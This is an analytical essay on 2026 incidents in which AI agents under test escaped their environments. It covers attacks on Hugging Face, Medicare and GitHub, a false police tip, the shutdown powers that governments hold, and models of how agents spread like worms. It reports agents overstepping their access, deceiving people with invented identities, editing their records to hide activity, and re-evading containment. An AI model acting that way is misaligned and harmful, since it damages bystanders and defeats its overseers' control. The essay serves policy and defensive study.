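OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safeguards against misuse reduced. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents working on these tasks left the test environment by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside it. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers.

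The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer by then, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents acted against Hugging Face from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of them within a single day. Many failed, but the agents got from one machine to administrator access on several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. They reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

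Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to pick out serious signals from the many routine ones, and several of those serious signals together exposed the intrusion. The security team cut off the intruder's network access, rebuilt the machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These steps were containment, like Colonial Pipeline's shutdown, so Hugging Face could take them without anyone's permission and without knowing who the attacker was.

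Hugging Face could have stopped the agents faster. AI had sped up the detection, but a person still had to see the alert, and the agents probably had administrator access for more than a day before the team shut them out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions that the agents spread through the company's clusters over a weekend, and that the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week.

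Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on July 16, when it still did not know whose model had attacked it. The FBI declined to comment on the case for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI had missed several chances to find out first. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not know what the first team had seen, so the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

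The two companies then needed several days to discover that they were dealing with the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference:

- On July 16, after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.
- On July 19 OpenAI detected an intrusion into its own systems and began to investigate.
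- On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that its agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible, and credited its own security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". That is fair for the break-in on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion from Hugging Face.

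Hugging Face's containment protected the company but did not stop the agents. From July 13 to 19, they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. They stopped only when OpenAI began shutting down the test runs, six days after Hugging Face had removed them.

The route of the attack also supports the ban on hacking back. The agents launched it from an application that a customer of another company, Modal, had left poorly secured. Over the whole incident they used four accounts on four outside services, including one as a relay and another to store data. Hugging Face would probably have hit one of these bystanders if it had struck back at the computers attacking it.

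### When AI models refuse to help the victim

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to review a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading AI models hosted by their developers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked many of the requests because they could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from somebody planning one. In a later technical report, quoted by Forlini, Hugging Face identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work".

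Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers without going through the developer's filters. Hugging Face's analysis agents used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They also separated real damage from activity meant to distract. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

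OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the attacking models, while the models the victim first chose still had theirs. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety filters. An attacker can also claim to be a victim, and a filter that let through anyone who made that claim would be useless. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

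That advice suits a company with many AI engineers and plenty of computing power, but a small waterworks has neither. It would do better with an account that an AI developer has already approved for security work, or with help from a shared center that has one. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access, but only after the attack. Checking an applicant takes time, so an owner who applies during an intrusion may not get an answer until it is over. The AI developer also decides whom to approve, so an owner's ability to defend itself now depends partly on a private company's rules about who counts as a defender.

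The episode matters more for recovery than for containment. Hugging Face had already detected the attack when the hosted models refused to help, and it could disconnect machines without them. But without a full analysis, it could not have been sure which credentials to replace, and the attacker might have used any it missed to get back in.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case went much worse, although the intrusion was smaller. An OpenAI agent in training was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, early on June 19 Australian time. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials.

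Nobody in Australia noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows what happened next through almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the breach internally, after searching through billions of past runs |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
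| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the flaw is real |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI waited about four weeks to report a breach it knew about, and Services Australia took a day and a half to open OpenAI's email. The agency did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, 11 days after opening the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The same article reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

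Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologized within a week in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers, and the company accepted it had botched the response (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

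Waiting for a complete account was the more serious mistake. The agency could still confirm the flaw in September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could presumably have used it as the agent had. A two-line warning in August would have been enough to start fixing the flaw.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies, and the breach has strengthened the case for an AI safety law that it wants to introduce in 2027. None of its existing powers had helped. It can take over the defense of an owner's systems in an emergency, but only if someone knows about the emergency. The owner in this case was itself a government agency, so the usual concern that a company will be reluctant to hand evidence to the authorities did not apply. The information still moved slowly from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

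### A government test that reached outsiders

AISI tests new AI models for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. In late July it ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, which was common practice for such tests. The agents went beyond their task by using the access AISI had given them, so they did not need to escape from a closed system.

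AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share software. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code.

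Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned a software maintainer that code submitted by a rogue Mythos 5 agent contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent then tried to hide what it had done and used a false account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI's security staff noticed the unsanctioned actions on the morning of July 28, three days after they began, when a general alarm picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day. By the time it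 published its report on August 4, AISI had also told GitHub and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the test took up strangers' time and exposed them to deception without their consent, and the institute admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. This complicates any plan that relies on a central authority to handle rogue agents, because an authority has to run dangerous agents to study them. AISI reacted much faster than the two companies, but it was watching a single experiment and could switch everything off. The institute is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

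### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed several milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around a limit on their browsing, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House, and described the effects as minimal.

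On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote in the police form that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The department still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the tip (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)).

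This barely counts as a rogue agent, since the harm was slight and Anthropic could have ended the run if it had been watching. But a flood of such tips could waste a lot of detectives' time, and a spam filter is a weak defense against a better-written tip. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches this kind of behavior.

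### Who was watching?

| Incident | Began | When did those running the agent notice? | When did the people affected know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9 | After 10 days | Within 4.5 days, from their own monitoring |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | Within 54 days | After 84 days, from OpenAI's email |
| Open-source project | July 25 | After 3 days | Within 3 days, from a student's warning |
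| Philadelphia police | July 18 | Within about 2 months | After about 2 months, from Anthropic |

Targets who were paying attention caught the agent about as soon as the people running it did, or sooner. When no target was paying attention, the developer discovered the problem only by searching its own records, which took weeks or months. This is good evidence for the owner's half of the traditional division of labor. Monitoring and careful review worked against attackers whose identity and motives were unknown, and Hugging Face's defenders did not need an AI agent that could act on its network.

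Little evidence supports the state's half of this division of labor. The government's usual advantage is that it can combine reports from many victims, but two companies traced the Hugging Face attack to its source by talking to each other. They did so within a week of the attack's end, while botnet investigations tend to take months. An agency with both companies' information might have been faster. OpenAI knew on July 4 that agents had damaged one of its internal services, and Hugging Face had its log by July 13. No public account suggests that any agency had both pieces of information.

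After the attack was over and Hugging Face had disclosed it, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the opportunities and risks of AI agents, and Representative Ted Lieu drafted the AI Kill Switch Act.

The traditional division also leaves out the developer. In these four incidents, the agents' models ran on computers controlled by an AI company or AISI, which could end the attack by stopping the runs. Stopping the runs counts as containment, even though the damage was on someone else's network. Nobody had to break into a third party's computer, so the cases provide no evidence of how well a state could interdict a rogue agent.

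In these cases, the off switch was of little use to anyone who didn't know it was needed. Laws that require owners to report incidents would not have fixed this, because Services Australia didn't know it had anything to report until OpenAI wrote to it. Requiring developers to warn the people affected by their agents within days, before the investigation was complete, would have helped more.

These agents were trying to get test answers or data, or to complete a task, and as far as anyone can tell, none was resisting anyone trying to stop it. They stayed on machines where their operators could find them. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that whenever the agent tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

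Two details point the other way. The AISI agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people challenged it, and considered continuing under a new identity. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet as soon as the company rebuilt the service they had misused. In both cases, the agents seem to have been getting around obstacles to a task rather than hiding from whoever could switch them off. An agent that did want to hide might use the same methods, and it would have more reason to leave the developer's computers.

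Four cases are also a poor guide to how often this happens, since they include only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. Anthropic has done the most thorough publicly known search. In July it looked through about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which it discovered in August only because it was gathering records for outside reviewers. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That suggests serious break-ins are rare at this one company, although the January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

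## Who could order a rogue AI stopped, and would the order work?

In the incidents of June and July 2026, the people running the agents were willing to stop them once they knew what was happening. A government order matters when a developer refuses, denies that anything is wrong, or lacks information that the government has. As of December 2026, the United States has no law written for these cases, but the government has used export law to force two AI models offline. The European Union can order a model off its market. Both powers work through the company that offers the model, so they are of little use once an agent runs on computers the company does not control.

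### The order against Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it shut off both models for everyone that night (Fortune, 2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

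The government was worried about misuse, not about a rogue agent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

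The order took effect within hours, but its legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Export law also restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. The Commerce Department would have a stronger case if a developer gave foreigners the weights. A company challenged the order in court on June 23.

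An export order of this kind controls who may use a model but doesn't restrict what the model does. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for its American staff. If OpenAI had received the same letter in early July, its American engineers could have continued the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The government also influences when companies release new models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request and received approval for a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This review is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory review without a basis in statute. But companies that saw what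 happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse.

The administration has not published the rules of this review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a limit could affect testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. A review of releases would not have stopped the agents in the four incidents of 2026, because they were all in training or testing.

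### Powers in Europe, China and Australia

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require the company behind it to reduce a risk. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article says "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as measures that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can require. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, mentioned the power to recall models.

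These powers suit a dispute that lasts months better than an attack that lasts hours. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office also prefers to begin with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described the incidents as the first test of the rules. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not end an experiment on a server in California, though the threat of losing European customers might persuade the company to end it.

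China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service that breaks the law. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they might not cover an agent that escaped while a company was testing an unreleased model.

Australia's emergency powers over infrastructure owners cover data storage and processing. If a rogue agent were causing a serious incident from an Australian data center and the owner could not or would not act, the government could probably order the owner to disconnect it, or send in the Australian Signals Directorate. The government has no such power over the American servers where OpenAI trains its models.

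### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order an AI system shut down. The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

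Any of four events would allow an order:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from whatever is monitoring it or could shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

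Under the bill, companies would have to be able to stop their systems, cut off individual users and report any such event within 15 days of learning about it. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures when there is only a credible risk, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A full shutdown could harm infrastructure owners, since a hospital that uses the same model to sort its security alerts would lose it. The bill requires the department to consider that danger when it writes the rules.

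In an emergency, the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then order action "proportionate" to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check.

Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum daily fine, a company just above the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. But a system that earns $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so its developer would lose more by switching it off than by paying the fine. The fine exceeds the lost revenue only for systems that earn less than about $7.3 billion a year. For the largest developers, the more serious threat is probably the court order that the Attorney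 General could seek.

The bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company sells, and at least one of the models OpenAI was testing was unreleased, so it had no customers or revenue.

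The gap may be partly due to timing, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) nevertheless presented the bill and the attack together. The department could fix part of the problem itself, since it would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. But the testing exclusion is in the definition of an incident, which only Congress could change. It would make sense to exclude a test only while the agent stays inside the test environment.

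The 15-day reporting limit would have helped in the Medicare case if the bill had applied to it. OpenAI had recorded that breach by August 12, so its report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before the company wrote to the Australian government. But the report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). There is no public sign that either chamber had voted on it by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

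### Where is the agent running?

An order can only stop an agent if it reaches somebody who controls the computers. This depends on where the agent is:

| Where the agent runs | Who can switch it off? | Who has the legal right? | Are they the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers | The developer | The developer, as owner; a government's power to compel it is limited or disputed | Yes |
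| In a customer's cloud account | The customer and the cloud company, and often the developer | The same companies, under their contracts; a court can order them to act | Mostly |
| On hijacked machines | Each machine's owner, or police who can reach it remotely | Each owner for its own machine; police with a warrant, usually only in their own country | Only in part |
| On a computer abroad, as a copy of open weights | Whoever runs the computer | That person, and the government of that country | Often, but outside the reach of the country under attack |

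In most of the 2026 incidents, the AI was running on the developer's servers. This is the easiest case to deal with, because the developer can end the run. A legal order helps only if the developer is unwilling to do so, and a law like the Kill Switch Act would be most useful here.

An agent in a customer's cloud account is usually a program that gets its instructions from a model on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off the model, but that may not be enough. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to check whether their software still sent requests to the withdrawn models through other suppliers, and what it did when a model was unavailable. If the program automatically switches to another developer's model, the agent keeps running. The cloud company can close the whole account, which is more reliable but also stops everything else the customer runs there. If a power company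 keeps its billing system in the same account, the shutdown may affect its customers.

The owner of a hijacked router can unplug it but usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. The FBI has cleaned such machines under warrants, but only inside the United States and after weeks or months of preparation. An order to the model's developer would not stop an agent that runs on its own copy of the weights. If the agent still depended on the developer's servers, cutting off its access would stop it on every hijacked machine at once. Investigators should therefore try to find out early which model an agent uses and where that model runs.

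A rogue AI could run abroad as a copy of open weights. Khawam writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the American government little room to restrict publication. Even a complete ban would not remove the copies people already have. It would also take a tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its network.

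The Kill Switch Act would be weakest in this last situation. Its orders go to a company that earns large sums from a system, so they may not reach a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them. Even a developer willing to comply could not switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

### When nobody within reach controls the machines

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, Rosen and colleagues study AI agents that could run long hacking campaigns without human direction, at the level of today's best criminal groups. Based on past trends, they estimate that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, or sooner if progress speeds up. States and criminals would want these agents as weapons, but operators might also lose control of them.

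Ee and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen with the earliest such agents, because a rogue agent would have to keep itself running, stick to its own goals and resist everyone trying to shut it down, all at once. But they warn that it may be hard to foresee when agents will become able to do this, so governments should prepare.

An agent without an operator would need computers and probably money. Ee and colleagues therefore want cloud and financial companies to check more carefully who their customers are, and governments to have legal and technical means of cutting an agent off. Companies that are neither the victim nor the state would then do part of the work of stopping rogue agents. A cloud company, for example, might be the first to notice that a customer renting 400 servers does not seem to be a real person or company. The checks would not help against an agent that used only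 stolen computers, and Ee and colleagues do not expect any single measure to work reliably. They describe research on countermeasures as at an early stage.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organization RAND (Vermeer, 2025), considers a much more extreme case, in which an agent has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or of humanity. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

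- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment inside them, while power grids could suffer enormous damage. Other nuclear powers might take the explosions for the start of a war.
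- **Shutting down the internet.** It has few central points, and many of the organizations that would have to cooperate are outside the United States. A shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. It would also cut off the people fighting the agent from each other. At best it would stop the agent from spreading, but the existing copies would keep running.
- **Releasing other AI software against it.** One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the agent needs. Another would find copies of the agent and delete them. Both are speculative, and either could escape control itself.

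Vermeer concludes that none of these responses is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. Infrastructure owners would bear much of the harm he describes. A hospital would lose its power or its network whether the agent attacked it or the government used one of the first two responses.

Vermeer calls the AI software in the third response "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no agency. But a program that copies itself onto other people's machines and deletes things there without a person approving each step is hard to describe as non-agentic. If owners were given only non-agentic tools, as proposed, such software would have to belong to the state, which would face the same danger of losing control of it.

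The study covers only the worst case, so little of it applies to an agent running on a few hundred stolen machines. It also leaves out local measures by design. Vermeer thinks measures such as cutting the power to a data center would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets, but the power company would still have to carry out the instruction.

### Is any government ready?

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates AI models for the European Union had 36 staff just before the EU's new powers took effect. That may be enough to study a few models thoroughly, but it would be a small team for an emergency that needed round-the-clock staffing on top of the usual work.

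Comparable American figures are hard to find. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said of the June restrictions that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", in comments PYMNTS quoted from Politico. Khan is not a neutral witness, but the Kill Switch Act would give the job to CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, which RAND ran four times, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. AI had also taken control of robots, drones and the control systems of water and power supplies. The participants judged existing American capabilities insufficient, and they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to deal with other countries. Such an exercise shows what informed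 people expect to go wrong, but measuring how fast an agency would find an agent or get a server disconnected would take a practical drill with cloud companies and infrastructure owners.

Identifying the agent also matters legally, because until officials know whose model it is and where it runs, they don't know whom to order to stop it. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said at a panel on the summer's incidents that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient", according to the institute's website. Arnold called for mandatory reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and clearly defined government response capabilities.

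If the machines are in another country, its government has to help. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be valuable when an agent runs on Chinese servers, or when Chinese officials might mistake an escaped American agent for an American attack. But neither government can compel the other to act on a request. There seems to be no public account of who would answer a call, how quickly, or whether anyone has used the channel.

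### Could a president abuse the power?

A government that can switch off an AI model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and the Commerce Department's letter in June did not explain its security concern in detail. Outsiders could not tell whether the order responded to a real danger, was part of that fight, or both. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election. It also worries that officials could demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release.

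The same think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for open weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

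Fear of abuse is more a reason to write a careful law than to have none. Without a law, officials can still improvise with export controls, as they did in June, and the limits on those controls are less clear. The Kill Switch Act at least defines what counts as an emergency and requires the department to report each order to Congress. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

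These safeguards have weaknesses. The department would judge complaints about its own orders, and if it did not answer within five days, the company would lose. The order would stay in force in the meantime, which is sensible when an agent is attacking hospitals but harmful if the department is wrong. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require the department to tell the public why it acted.

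A better rule would let an order take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. If such a rule had applied in June with a three-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence about Fable 5 by the following Monday.

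## Does the division hold against an agent that spreads and adapts?

An agent that copies itself across hijacked machines soon has too many hosts for a shutdown order to reach them all. Under the proposal, thousands of owners would have to remove it from their own machines, and the state would have to deal with the copies elsewhere. This can work if defenders remove copies faster than the agent makes new ones.

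### A simple model of spread

Call any machine on which the agent is running a foothold. Before somebody removes it, each foothold leads to roughly this many new ones:

new footholds per foothold = attempts per day × chance of success × days until removal

If the result is above 1, the agent spreads. If it is below 1, the agent dies out. The numbers in this table are only an illustration:

| Where the agent is running | Attempts per day | Chance of success | Days until removal | New footholds |
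|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of poorly hardened owners | 50 | 1% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Machines of better hardened owners | 50 | 0.3% | 5 | 0.75 |
| A rented machine that no victim controls | 50 | 0.3% | 60 | 9 |

If each compromised machine leads to 2.5 more on average, the tenth round of copying alone adds about 9,500 machines. If it leads to only 0.75, the agent compromises an average of four machines, including the first, and then disappears. Hardening therefore doesn't have to block every copy to stop an outbreak.

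Hardening lowers the agent's chance of success and containment shortens the time until it is removed, so an owner that is slow to patch can partly make up for it by noticing intruders sooner. Most victims take longer than five days, though Hugging Face needed about four and a half. At Mandiant's median of 11 days until detection, even the better hardened owners would allow 1.65 new footholds, and the agent would spread.

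Victims can block traffic from a rented machine, but they can't switch it off. In 60 days, the agent would use it to take over nine machines belonging to the better hardened owners. Each of those takeovers leads to four break-ins in total, counting itself, so the rented machine causes 36. The outbreak grows by itself only if more than one in 36 break-ins lets the agent rent another machine, for example with stolen payment details. Shutting the rented machine down after five days would reduce the 36 break-ins to three.

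Hardening and containment can be enough where owners control the machines. Otherwise, somebody has to interdict the agent or get the company that rents out the machine to stop it.

### Computer worms and AI that copies itself

Research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, found the same threshold long ago. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, proves that a worm probing random addresses is certain to die out only if each infected machine makes at most 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that an attempt finds a vulnerable machine. For Code Red, which infected about 360,000 machines in July 2001, the limit was 11,930 attempts per machine.

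Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many addresses each infected computer tries in total, not on how fast it tries them. Sellke and her colleagues therefore proposed capping the number of different addresses a computer may contact over several weeks. They calculated that a cap of 10,000 would have given a 99% chance of keeping Code Red to fewer than 360 infected machines.

An AI agent could still spread under a cap that loose because it chooses its targets. If 1% of its attempts succeed, stopping it would require a cap of 100 addresses, which would probably disrupt ordinary office work. A pump controller, however, needs to reach only a few known machines, so its owner can block everything else with a fixed rule. The rule requires no AI and works even if nobody has noticed the agent.

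*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm directed by an open-weight language model and released on an isolated test network of 33 machines. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, but this one examined each target and wrote an attack to suit it. About 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and in 88% of those cases it started a new copy. In 15 week-long runs, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average and took roughly five days to reach half the network.

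The worm needed no account with an AI company, so no company could have cut it off. In the main runs, its computing power came from a shared pool, but in a separate test it installed its own language model on captured machines in about two-thirds of attempts.

The network was easy to attack. The researchers had planted a weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a worm can spread, but it provides little evidence about whether owners could contain it. If only one in 100 machines had a usable weakness, the worm's overall chance of success would be about 0.39% (44% × 88% × 1%). At 50 attempts a day for five days before removal, each foothold would lead to 0.97 new ones, just under the one needed for the worm to keep spreading. With two weak machines in 100, it would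 lead to 1.9. Fifty attempts a day is a high estimate for this worm, though, since it needed hundreds of calls to its language model for each target.

The average number of new infections per infected machine can also mislead. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* notes that this number is easy to define only when every machine can infect every other equally easily. On a real network, an office laptop may be able to reach thousands of machines and a pump controller only three.

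### What if the agent gets better?

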